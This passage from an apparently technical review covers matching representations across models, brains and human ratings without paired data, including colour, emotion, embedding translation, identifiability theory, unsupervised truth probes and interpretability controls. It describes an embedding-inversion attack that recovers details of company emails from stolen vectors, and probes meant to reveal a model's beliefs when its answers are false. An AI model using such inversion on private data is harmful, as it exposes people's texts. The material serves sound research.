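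For most of the other networks trained on labels or captions, the lowest-cost plan was at chance, but the most accurate of the 500 plans matched about 10% of the objects correctly. A researcher without the pairing could not have identified this better plan, because it did not have the lowest cost. The most accurate plan for any self-supervised network matched 1.46% of the objects correctly. Takahashi and colleagues count this as chance, but it amounts to 27 objects, several times what the best of 500 random matchings would get, so there may be a weak correspondence.

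They also checked whether objects were matched to the right category, such as animal, food or vehicle. The three best CLIP models put about 50% of objects in the correct one of 20 categories, against about 15% by chance. Self-supervised networks were at chance in their lowest-cost matchings. But when they grouped each network's vectors into clusters, several self-supervised networks' clusters agreed with the human categories about as well as those of networks trained on labels. These self-supervised networks therefore contain the broad categories, but the distances between their vectors weren't close enough to the human ones for blind matching to find them.

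Takahashi and colleagues conclude that fine-grained human-like representations depend on linguistic information. The experiment fits this but doesn't establish it, because the CLIP models also learned from different and often much larger sets of images than most of the other models. The solver may also have missed good matchings for the self-supervised networks, given that there were 1,854 objects. Comparing the objective value of the true pairing with the lowest value the solver found would help to rule that out.

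### Colour judgements

Kawakita and colleagues asked whether GPT models' colour judgements have the same structure as people's. People rated how different two colours looked on a scale from 0 to 7. The pairs came from a set of 93 colours, and the team averaged the ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision. GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4 rated all the same pairs from their hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. The study compares only behaviour, since it didn't use activations or vectors from inside the GPT models. Kawakita and colleagues say it's unclear whether GPT-4's internal representation of colour resembles the human one.

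The baselines were two standard formulas for the difference between colours, RGB and LAB. RGB measures distance using red, green and blue light, and LAB is designed to approximate human vision.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of distances, pairing known | Colours matched without the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% (4) |
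| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% (11) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% (5) |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% (7) |

A random matching gets one colour right on average. LAB ranks just below GPT-4 by correlation, but blind matching worked well for GPT-4 and almost not at all for LAB. As with the calm and angry messages, broad groups alone can produce a high correlation, but an exact matching also depends on the smaller distances between neighbouring shades. GPT-4's result therefore can't come from applying the LAB or RGB formula to the codes. It could come from text in its training data that describes how colours look to people. A version of GPT-4 that saw patches of colour instead of hex codes did nearly as well.

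The last row shows how strict the test is. The ratings of 257 people with red-green colour blindness could hardly be matched with those of people with typical vision, even though both groups looked at the same colours. A failed matching therefore doesn't mean that two systems have little in common.

### Emotions evoked by video clips

*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to emotions, again comparing behaviour with behaviour. Participants watched 550 short clips and rated how strongly they felt emotions from a set of 80, with four people rating each emotion. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated from the same clips how strongly people would feel these emotions.

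To estimate how well any rater could do, the team split the human ratings of each emotion into two groups of two people. The distances between clips correlated at 0.86 between the groups, but blind matching of one group's ratings to the other's paired only 16.4% of the clips correctly. The ratings were noisy because each emotion had so few raters.

Gemini's distances correlated with people's at 0.56, and blind matching paired 13 of 550 clips correctly, or 2.4%. When the team repeated the analysis with shuffled human ratings, it still paired 1.0% to 1.2% correctly, or five to seven clips. A single random matching gets one clip right on average, but the best of several hundred would get close to the shuffled result. The shuffled result is the fairer baseline, which puts Gemini's 2.4% at about twice chance rather than 13 times.

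Gemini did better on broad groups of clips. When the clips were sorted into ten groups by the emotions people reported, the matching put 50.5% of them in the right group. Matching one half of the human data to the other put 66.2% in the right group, and shuffled ratings put 17% to 19% there. Results were similar on a second dataset of 2,184 clips and 34 emotions, where 1.7% of clips were matched exactly and 54.6% were put in the right group. Gemini's estimates were poor for clips that depend on context. For example, when a person on a sled narrowly avoided being hit by a car, viewers mostly reported relief, but Gemini rated amusement highest.

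Asanuma and colleagues also matched only the 100 clips on which Gemini agreed best with people, and accuracy rose to 17%. They point out that selecting clips this way inevitably raises accuracy. On the same 100 clips, accuracy between the two human groups was 41%.

### Translating between systems that saw different items

All the methods so far assume that both systems processed the same items, in an unknown order, but often the items differ. For example, the available data might be activation vectors from one model for one set of messages and from another model for a different set. These vectors can't be paired, but it may still be possible to learn a function that translates vectors from one model's space into the other's.

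#### vec2vec

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the vectors that a model produces to summarise a whole text. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network that maps vectors from both models into a shared space and from there into either model's space. It never sees two vectors of the same text. Four requirements guide the training:

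- Translated vectors should look real. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back again should also return unchanged. Researchers call this cycle consistency.
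- The similarities between texts should stay the same after translation. This plays the role that distances play in Gromov-Wasserstein matching.

Jha and colleagues trained a translator on two sets of a million passages that shared no passages, and tested it on new texts. For each text, they translated its vector from one model's space and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other space came from the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of texts across all 20 directed pairs of five embedding models.

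The comparison methods, which included Gromov-Wasserstein matching, had an easier task because they received the full list of candidate vectors. They matched almost nothing between models derived from different base models. They matched nearly everything between models that shared a base model, but those vectors were already so similar that comparing them without translation worked just as well.

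When Jha and colleagues removed single components of vec2vec, accuracy on one pair of models dropped from 91% to zero. The method also needs a lot of data. With a million vectors on one side, accuracy on that pair was 81% when the other side had 50,000 vectors and 1% when it had 10,000, so a thousand customer messages would be far too few.

Translation worked less well further from the training data of web search queries and Wikipedia text. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different base models. For translations to and from CLIP's text vectors, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it from several starting points and kept the best run. A researcher without pairs has to choose the best run by a criterion that doesn't need pairs, such as cycle consistency.

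The team's motive was security, because someone who steals a database of embeddings but has no access to the model that made them could translate them into a known model's space and recover information about the original texts. For some pairs of models, the recovered text revealed information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails.

#### A linear version

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the trained translator with a rotation, which keeps all distances and angles as they are. The method returns to quadratic assignment, but on a problem small enough to solve:

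1. Subtract each model's average vector and scale all vectors to the same length.
2. Group the vectors of each model into 20 clusters, and compute the similarities between the cluster centres within each model.
3. Match the 20 centres of one model with the 20 of the other by quadratic assignment. Run the solver 30 times and keep the matching with the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new clusters, 30 times in all. Describe every text by its similarities to all the matched centres. Texts from the two models now have comparable descriptions.
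5. Pair each text from the first model with the average of the 50 most similar texts from the second, and find the rotation that best fits these approximate pairs.
6. Rotate the first model's vectors, find their nearest neighbours in the second model's space, fit a new rotation, and repeat. A final step corrects the rotation once, using the centres of 500 smaller clusters.

Individual matchings of cluster centres are often wrong, but combining 30 of them reduces the effect of the errors. Clustering also removes the need for shared items, because two large samples of similar text should contain roughly the same themes.

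Dar tested the same 20 pairs of models with 60,000 passages, holding out 8,192 for testing. The correct text was the nearest neighbour for 96% to 100% of the test passages. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. Because a rotation is enough, the success can't come from a flexible network bending one space into the shape of the other. The shapes still differ, since the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its true counterpart was between 0.49 and 0.71, well below 1. That was enough to identify the counterpart among 8,192 candidates.

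The method had trouble with one pair of models, for which Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30. Even then, accuracy was sometimes only about 90%. A researcher without known item pairs couldn't measure accuracy and would need another sign that a setting had failed.

### From one brain to another

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied Dar's method to fMRI recordings. Eight people had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each, and most of the photographs were seen by only one person. Raw fMRI responses are too noisy to match, so the team first trained an encoder for each person, using only that person's recordings, to compress the responses into shorter vectors. The training pushed together the vectors for repeated showings of the same photograph.

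They then looked for a rotation from each person's space to each other person's, excluding photographs that both had seen. The result depended on the random starting clusters, so they computed ten candidate rotations for each pair of people. To choose among the candidates without paired photographs, they used consistency across people. Rotating from the first person's space to the second's and then to the third's should give nearly the same result as rotating directly from the first to the third.

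The test used 515 photographs that everyone had seen but that were left out of training. After rotating one person's vector for a photograph, the team checked whether the nearest of the other person's 515 vectors belonged to the same photograph.

| Method | Correct photograph found |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.2% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching on compressed raw responses | 1.1% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching on the encoders' vectors | 46.5% |
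| Rotation found without pairs | 78% |
| The same, after combining all rotations into one shared space | 82% |
| Rotation fitted to up to 485 paired photographs | 88% |

Knowing the pairs therefore raised accuracy by only about ten points over the unpaired rotation. An ordinary linear regression fitted to the same pairs reached 77%, slightly worse than the unpaired rotation, probably because 485 pairs are too few to fit that many weights. The encoders were essential, as the two Gromov-Wasserstein rows show. The rotation also beat Gromov-Wasserstein matching on the encoders' vectors, even though that method used the 515 test vectors from both people, probably because the rotation used thousands of other photographs.

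The 78% is an average over 56 directed pairs of people, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Accuracy was nearly perfect between the two people with the most reliable recordings. The team notes that all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have made the eight spaces more alike than the brain responses are. They also note that the recordings were of unusually high quality, and that it's unknown whether the method works with noisier ones.

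The same study also compared brains with artificial networks, this time using pairs. The team fitted the nearest equivalent of a rotation from a network's final layer to each person's vectors, using the thousands of photographs that person had seen. With the best of four networks, this map picked the right photograph from the 515 in 29% of cases. Ridge regression, which can also stretch and shrink directions, reached 51%. A rotation found without pairs is unlikely to beat one fitted with them, so blind matching would probably do much worse between a network and a brain than between two brains.

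## When a mapping can be recovered, and when it cannot

Blind matching worked well for GPT-4's colour judgements but almost not at all for the LAB formula. A better solver can't always fix such a failure, because sometimes several answers fit the data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a question of identifiability. A researcher must choose which questions an explanation has to answer, which explanations to allow and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher chose in advance to ignore, such as a rotation of the axes. More data of the same kind makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

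A researcher can hope to recover the mapping between activations and an outside signal if the two systems share structure, that structure has no symmetry, the noise is low enough for the number of items and dimensions, and the allowed mappings are restricted.

### Shared structure

Matching by distances assumes that messages with similar activations also have similar scores. But a layer may arrange messages mostly by topic. Two complaints about parcels, one furious and one polite, would then be close together in the activations and far apart in the scores. A wrong pairing could therefore fit better than the true one. A wrong pairing did fit better for one pair of models that Schnaus and colleagues tested. Giving more weight to the directions that track anger would help, but finding those directions normally requires paired items.

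Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that systems trained independently on text, images, sound and brain recordings share much of their geometry, though the strength of the correspondence varies. In one study they describe, word-similarity tables computed from listeners' electrical brain responses correlated at only about 0.06 to 0.09 with tables computed from text embeddings. A correlation this weak can be real but still not be enough to identify which word in one table corresponds to which word in the other.

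Ramidi and Scharp also doubt that the shared geometry reveals anything deep about reality. It could come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the human surroundings that produced all the data. A matching can succeed whatever the source, but the source affects what success means. If two systems agree only because both preserve similarities already present in the pixels, a correct matching is weak evidence of what either has learned.

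### Symmetry

Suppose messages A, B and C form a triangle in the activations. A and B are 3 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. In the table of scores, rows 1 and 2 are 3.1 apart, rows 2 and 3 are 2.9 apart, and rows 1 and 3 are 5.1 apart.

| Rows matched to A, B, C | Score distances compared with 3, 3, 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.1, 2.9, 5.1 | 0.03 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.9, 3.1, 5.1 | 0.03 |
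| Any other order | One short side compared with 5.1 | 8.03 or 8.83 |

The two best matchings tie exactly, because swapping A and C leaves every distance in the activations unchanged. More precise scores wouldn't break the tie, since both matchings would fit perfectly even if the score distances were exactly 3, 3 and 5.

One known pair can break the tie if it involves an item on which the two matchings disagree. Learning that A belongs to row 1 rules out the second matching, but learning that B belongs to row 2 rules out neither, since both put B there. When $T$ matchings tie because of a symmetry, each known pair for an item on which the remaining matchings disagree rules out at least half of them, so at most $\log_2T$ such pairs are needed. If all three sides were equal, all six matchings would tie, and two known pairs would identify the correct one.

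Known pairs also help when there is no exact tie. Ramidi and Scharp describe a model of how children learn words that starts with some words already matched to pictures. Given two new words and two new pictures, it picks the pairing whose similarities to the known concepts agree best. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

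Rating scales are often symmetric. Four messages rated 1, 2, 9 and 10 for anger have the same pattern of distances when the scale is reversed, so the distances can't show which pair is the angry one. A lopsided set of ratings removes the problem. If 900 messages are calm and 100 are angry, only one way of matching the ratings to the activations lines up their crowded ends.

### Noise, items and dimensions

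To work out how much noise a matching can tolerate, researchers study a simple model called the Procrustes-Wasserstein problem. Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, write it as

$$y_i=Qx_{\pi(i)}+\sigma z_i$$

There are $n$ items, and each $x$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $Q$ is an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection, $\pi$ is the unknown pairing, $z_i$ is noise drawn from the same distribution as $x$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The problem is difficult because both the rotation and the pairing are unknown. A standard matrix calculation would give the best rotation if the pairing were known, and the Hungarian algorithm would give the best pairing if the rotation were known.

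Even and colleagues show that solving this problem is equivalent to matching items from the two tables of inner products alone, so the results are also relevant to matching by similarities within each system. However, the two sides must have the same number of dimensions, which Gromov-Wasserstein matching doesn't require.

The results depend on how $d$ compares with $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ messages. The noise can also be expressed as a correlation $\rho$ between each coordinate of $y$ and the same coordinate of the rotated $x$, with $\rho^2=1/(1+\sigma^2)$.

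| Dimensions | What can be recovered | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Far below $\log n$ | Every pair | $\sigma$ far below $n^{-2/d}$ |
| Far below $\log n$ | Nearly every pair | $\sigma$ far below $n^{-1/d}$ |
| Far below $\log n$ | A partner close to the true one, for most items | $\sigma$ far below $d^{-1/2}$ |
| Far above $\log n$ | Every pair, with unlimited computing | $\rho^2$ above a constant times the larger of $\log n/d$ and $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ |
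| Far above $\log n$ | Every pair, in polynomial time | $\rho^2>0.58$, or $\sigma$ below about 0.85 |

Messages crowd together when there are only a few dimensions. With 1,000 messages in two dimensions, each message is around $1000^{-1/2}\approx0.03$ from its nearest neighbour. Noise larger than that makes neighbours indistinguishable, and adding messages shrinks the distance further. Much more noise is tolerable if confusing near neighbours counts as a small error. Takahashi and colleagues' image networks fit this pattern, since they put far more objects in the right category than they matched exactly.

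With many dimensions, the items are far apart and the noise partly averages out. Even and colleagues proved in 2024 that the best-fitting pairing and rotation are almost entirely correct if the noise shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Their upper bound on the share of wrong pairs includes the term $60\sigma^2$, so it is uninformative once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.13.

*High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (Niu, Schramm and Xu, 2026) proves much stronger results, which supply the last two rows of the table. Its fast algorithm uses quantities that stay correlated between $X$ and $Y$ despite the unknown rotation. The product of two items' entries in one column of $X$ is correlated with the product of the matching items' entries in any column of $Y$, and multiplying these two products gives $\rho^2/d$ on average. Single entries of $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, because their product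 averages to zero over random rotations.

The algorithm links many such pairs of items into tree-shaped patterns that start from one item. For each tree shape, it adds up the products over all patterns of that shape, and these totals form the item's signature. It then pairs items whose signatures agree closely enough. Once nearly all items have partners, it uses the matched pairs as reference points to place the rest. The threshold of 0.58 comes from the number of different tree shapes, which grows almost threefold with each added edge, so longer trees add more evidence than noise only when $\rho^4$ exceeds 0.338.

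#### What is possible and what is computable

If we ignore the unspecified constant, the condition for unlimited computing with 1,000 items and 4,096 dimensions is $\rho^2$ above about 0.08, far below 0.58. *Computational thresholds in high-dimensional statistics* (2025) calls such a difference an informational-computational gap. In this gap, a brute-force search would find something useful, but every known polynomial-time algorithm fails.

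Niu and colleagues leave open how far the gap can shrink. Their calculations suggest that counting trees can't work at correlations below 0.58, but for related problems, other algorithms work at any fixed correlation above zero. For the easier question of whether two datasets correspond at all, earlier work showed that a broad class of algorithms fails when $\rho^2$ is far below $1/\log n$. This suggests that some gap will remain.

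Detecting a correspondence can be much easier than recovering the pairs. *The broken sample problem revisited* (2025) compares the two tasks when the rotation is known but the pairing is not. In high dimensions, recovering every pair requires $\rho^2d\ge4\log n$, and recovering nearly all requires half that, but detection only requires $\rho^2d$ to be large. With 1,000 items and 100 dimensions, the correlation must be at least about 0.53 to recover every pair and 0.37 to recover nearly all, while detection becomes possible once it is well above 0.1. A researcher may therefore have good evidence that two tables describe the same messages without being able to match their rows.

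These thresholds apply to large $n$ and to data spread evenly over all dimensions, but real activations are rarely spread evenly. Delisle and Tan found almost all the variance along one direction in some layers, and 4,096 units in those layers may behave more like one dimension than like thousands. The number of units alone is therefore a poor guide to how much noise a matching will tolerate.

### The Ping-Pong algorithm

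Even and colleagues also propose a practical method, which alternates between the two easy problems:

1. Start from a table of weights that links every item equally to every row. Adjust the weights in small steps so that the two tables of inner products agree better.
2. Given the current links, compute the best rotation.
3. Given that rotation, compute the best one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm.
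4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Step 1 matters because the alternation can get stuck at a wrong solution if it starts from a bad pairing. Suppose both sides contain the values −3, 1 and 2 along one dimension, with no noise. The data identify the correct solution, which is the only one with zero error. If the algorithm starts by pairing −3 with 2, 1 with 1, and 2 with −3, the best "rotation" is to flip the sign. After the flip, the best pairing is still the starting one, so the algorithm stops with a total squared error of 6.

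In *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance*, Adamo, Corneli and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to initialise a similar algorithm and found that its success on randomly generated shapes depended on the choice. In the experiments of Even and colleagues, Ping-Pong beat an earlier alternating method in most settings with up to a few hundred points. Their proof covers only a single round and requires extremely little noise. Halving $\delta$, the share of wrong pairs that the researcher will accept, squares the already tiny noise limit. The limit is less strict in high dimensions, but it still falls as a power of $n$. Dar's mini-vec2vec initialises its rotation by matching clusters, then refines it by a similar alternation.

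### Restricting the mapping

If the mapping can be any function, every pairing fits exactly. Given 1,000 different activation vectors, some function sends each one to whatever score a proposed pairing assigns it. Blind matching can rule out wrong pairings only because a rotation isn't flexible enough to do this. A linear map can also fit every pairing exactly when a layer has more units than there are items, for the same reason that CCA can't tell real activations from random numbers.

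In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers test such claims with an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that one part should correspond to one of the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, replace that part of the first input's activations with the second's, convert the activations back and let the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the output matches what the algorithm would produce if its variable were replaced in the same way.

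With no limit on the alignment map, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that some activations lead to each possible output. A flexible enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the activations, looking up what the algorithm would do, and putting the network into a state that produces that answer.

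Experiments supported this. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Non-linear maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. However, the map needed to reach a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the score still held some information about training.

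Most researchers restrict the map to rotations or linear functions. This makes the test meaningful if the network encodes its variables linearly, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between a trivial test with an unrestricted map and a restricted test that relies on an assumption that may be false.

#### Spurious matches with linear maps

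Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an invented rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. English has no such rule, so no good alignment should exist.

Consider a layer reduced to two numbers, $g$ and $v$, where an invertible linear map can make gender seem to control a verb. The number $g$ is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the rest of the network does not use it. The number $v$ controls the verb, which is plural when $v$ is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so $v=-1$. An invertible linear map re-expresses the state as $g$ and $v-g$, and for "man" $v-g$ is 0. Replacing the man's $g$ with the woman's, leaving $v-g$ at 0, and converting back gives $v=0+1=+1$, so the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb, but only because converting back adds $g$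 to $v-g$.

In this example, a rotation could raise $v$ only to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. If the two genders were further apart along $g$, a rotation would also succeed. The paper proves that such matches exist for linear maps under stated conditions, and for rotations under stricter conditions.

On Pythia-1B, rotations had some effect on the verb, but maps that add a small linear step to the rotation had a much stronger one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same maps also seemed to find a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, which rotations had failed to find. This match was false, and it was more likely to mislead because other researchers had thought the variable plausible.

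Two checks showed that the mapping was spurious. First, the direction that separated the prompts was nearly at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two could be aligned for genuine subject-verb agreement. Second, removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need them, though not proof, since a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model could still encode a carry variable in some other way.

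*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers work out which explanations the evidence can't distinguish between and report all of them. Choosing the simplest explanation won't always narrow them down to one, because two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

### Directions found without labels

Sometimes a researcher can find a direction but not its meaning. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to learn what a model takes to be true even when its answers are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. For each yes/no question, it creates one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and does the same for "No", so that the word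 itself doesn't separate the texts. A linear probe then turns each vector into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average of

$$L=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss does not determine whether a high output means true or false.

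On ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no", averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues left out a sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. In one model, starting the prompt with wrongly answered examples lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%.

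To settle the sign, they scored both ways of labelling the predictions on the test set and kept the better one. This slightly favours the method, since a useless probe would average about 52% rather than 50% on 400 test questions. They also suggest a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so the combined statement "both are true" must be false. The side where the probe puts the combined statement is therefore the false side.

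A few labelled questions are also enough to determine the sign. If the direction separates true from false with 90% accuracy, a majority vote over three labels gives the right sign 97% of the time. At 70% accuracy, it takes about 15 labels to be right 95% of the time, and at 60% it takes about 65.

#### Other features that satisfy the same condition

The hope behind CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition doesn't single out truth. For any yes/no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter q, a probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. They also proved that, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected,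 any probe can be changed into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss.

The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that the probe can be linear. But when units outnumber the training texts, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the questions with a loss close to zero. Which labelling training finds then depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser.

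Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what unsupervised methods find in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters:

- They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other two learned which word was there, as did many of the CCS runs.
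- They added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.
- They gave examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answers wrongly about companies. On new questions about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they differed only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.
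- On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they changed only the wording of the instructions, and accuracy changed substantially.

The first two experiments planted an unusually obvious feature, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary data. The last one planted no feature and is the most worrying for practical use. A supervised probe worked well throughout, so the activations did contain the information. It is also unclear what the probes detected. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that seems to follow Alice's opinion may only detect whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt.

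The consistency condition may also contribute little to CCS's accuracy. In the original study, classifying by the direction of greatest variance among the differences between "Yes" and "No" vectors was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, which depend on human choices. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

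#### What researchers have tried since

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the obvious distractions by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising the activations within each one. If the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form separate clusters, normalising removes the average difference between them. The method doesn't separate the model's own knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating.

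Other work changes the training. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses a different loss and adds a pretraining step to break the symmetry between the two classes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, so runs no longer disagree because of their random starting weights, but someone still has to work out what the resulting direction represents. The same paper cites VINC-S, a 2024 method that also uses agreement between paraphrases and can take labels when they are available.

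Farquhar and colleagues expect added consistency conditions to run into the same difficulty. Representing people's beliefs helps a language model predict what they write, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that few features would be this consistent, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, representing the views of political groups, cultures and famous people. Their experiments don't settle this, since they show that a method can find a simulated opinion instead of the model's own knowledge, but not how many such opinions a model stores.

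#### Labels that settle the meaning

Labels chosen to determine a direction's sign may not show what the direction tracks. If Alice is right about 90% of the questions, a direction that tracks her opinion will pass the three-label check almost as easily as one that tracks the truth. Questions that Alice gets wrong can distinguish the two. If the probe is 80% accurate at whatever it tracks, a majority vote over seven such questions will correctly identify whether it tracks her opinion or the truth about 97% of the time.

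With more candidates, each well-chosen question can rule out about half of them, so 20 questions could in principle separate a million candidates that make no errors. But the researcher has to know what the candidates are to choose the questions, and has to know the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the right answers will be hardest to know when a model can answer questions people can't, which is also when a direction for truth would be most useful.

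## Controls that a correspondence must pass

A probe can predict anger ratings on held-out messages for reasons unrelated to anything the model learned. The words of a message carry information about its tone, and even a network with random weights preserves some of it. Most controls therefore repeat the analysis with one factor removed, such as the true pairing of activations with ratings or the network's training. If the score stays just as high, the match doesn't depend on that factor. Another control adds a planted signal, a known correspondence that the method should find.

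| Control | Cost | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled signal | Seconds, on stored activations | A match by luck | Properties of the text that go with the signal |
| Input-only predictor | One small regression | A match that simple properties of the text explain | Whether random layers would do as well |
| Rotated activations | One matrix multiplication per rotation | Units that match no better than arbitrary directions | Any result that doesn't depend on the axes |
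| Randomised network | One pass over the data per network | A match that needs no training | Whether the model uses the information |
| Randomised autoencoder | A training run | Features whose scores need little learning | Whether the network itself learned anything |
| Planted signal | From one addition to training a new model | A method too weak to find such a signal | Whether real signals resemble the planted one |

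### Shuffled signals

Shuffling the ratings is the same as the permutation test. It can't detect a confound such as message length, because it also breaks the link between ratings and length, so the true pairing still scores higher than the shuffled ones even when length explains the correspondence.

The shuffle must also break the link the claim is about. In automated interpretability, one language model writes an explanation of a feature, and another uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. Shuffling the explanations tests whether the predictions depend on them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran this control on 49 autoencoder features of GPT-2 small. The correlation between one scorer's predictions and the true activations was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

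### Predictors that use only the input

An input-only predictor for the customer messages could use length, punctuation and word counts. It has to be simple because the network computes its activations from the text, so a predictor of unlimited complexity could copy the network and match any layer.

The way a test is built can also give away the answer. Chen examined a test stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of features, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the explanation. The pipeline had cut 91.3% of the positive excerpts so that the feature's strongest activation fell on the middle token. Over 500 features, the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

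Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks on negative examples had been placed at random, the rule would have scored 0.880. The language models rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. They may well have used the explanations, but their scores on this test can't show that they did.

#### Labels derived from a model's own activations

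*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies input-only controls to evidence that models can monitor their own activations. It first re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who trained a probe on a model's activations to detect whether a sentence describes an ethical violation. They sorted the probe's scores into two groups and used the groups as labels. They then gave the model a new prompt with labelled sentences and asked it to label others. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it has access to its own activations.

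However, the sentences in one group mostly describe violations and those in the other mostly don't, so the model could learn that rule from the examples, as in any classification task. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethics labels before training the probe. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell to near the score for always guessing the more common label, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results.

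The original study also derived labels from the direction along which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these labels from the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the first layer combines them. With 100 to 400 training examples, these probes matched or beat the model.

The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt. A prompt might assert that someone worked in London when the model remembers Paris. The researchers measured how easily they could decode each answer from the model's hidden states, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of only two names from each example, with no access to the rest of the prompt. On a test set where guessing gives 33%, the results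 were:

| Answer whose strength is predicted | Llama 3 70B | Probes on two names | Gemma 3 27B | Probes on two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | 47% | 49–50% | 45% | 52–53% |
| Answer in the prompt | 39% | 51–54% | 41% | 48–50% |

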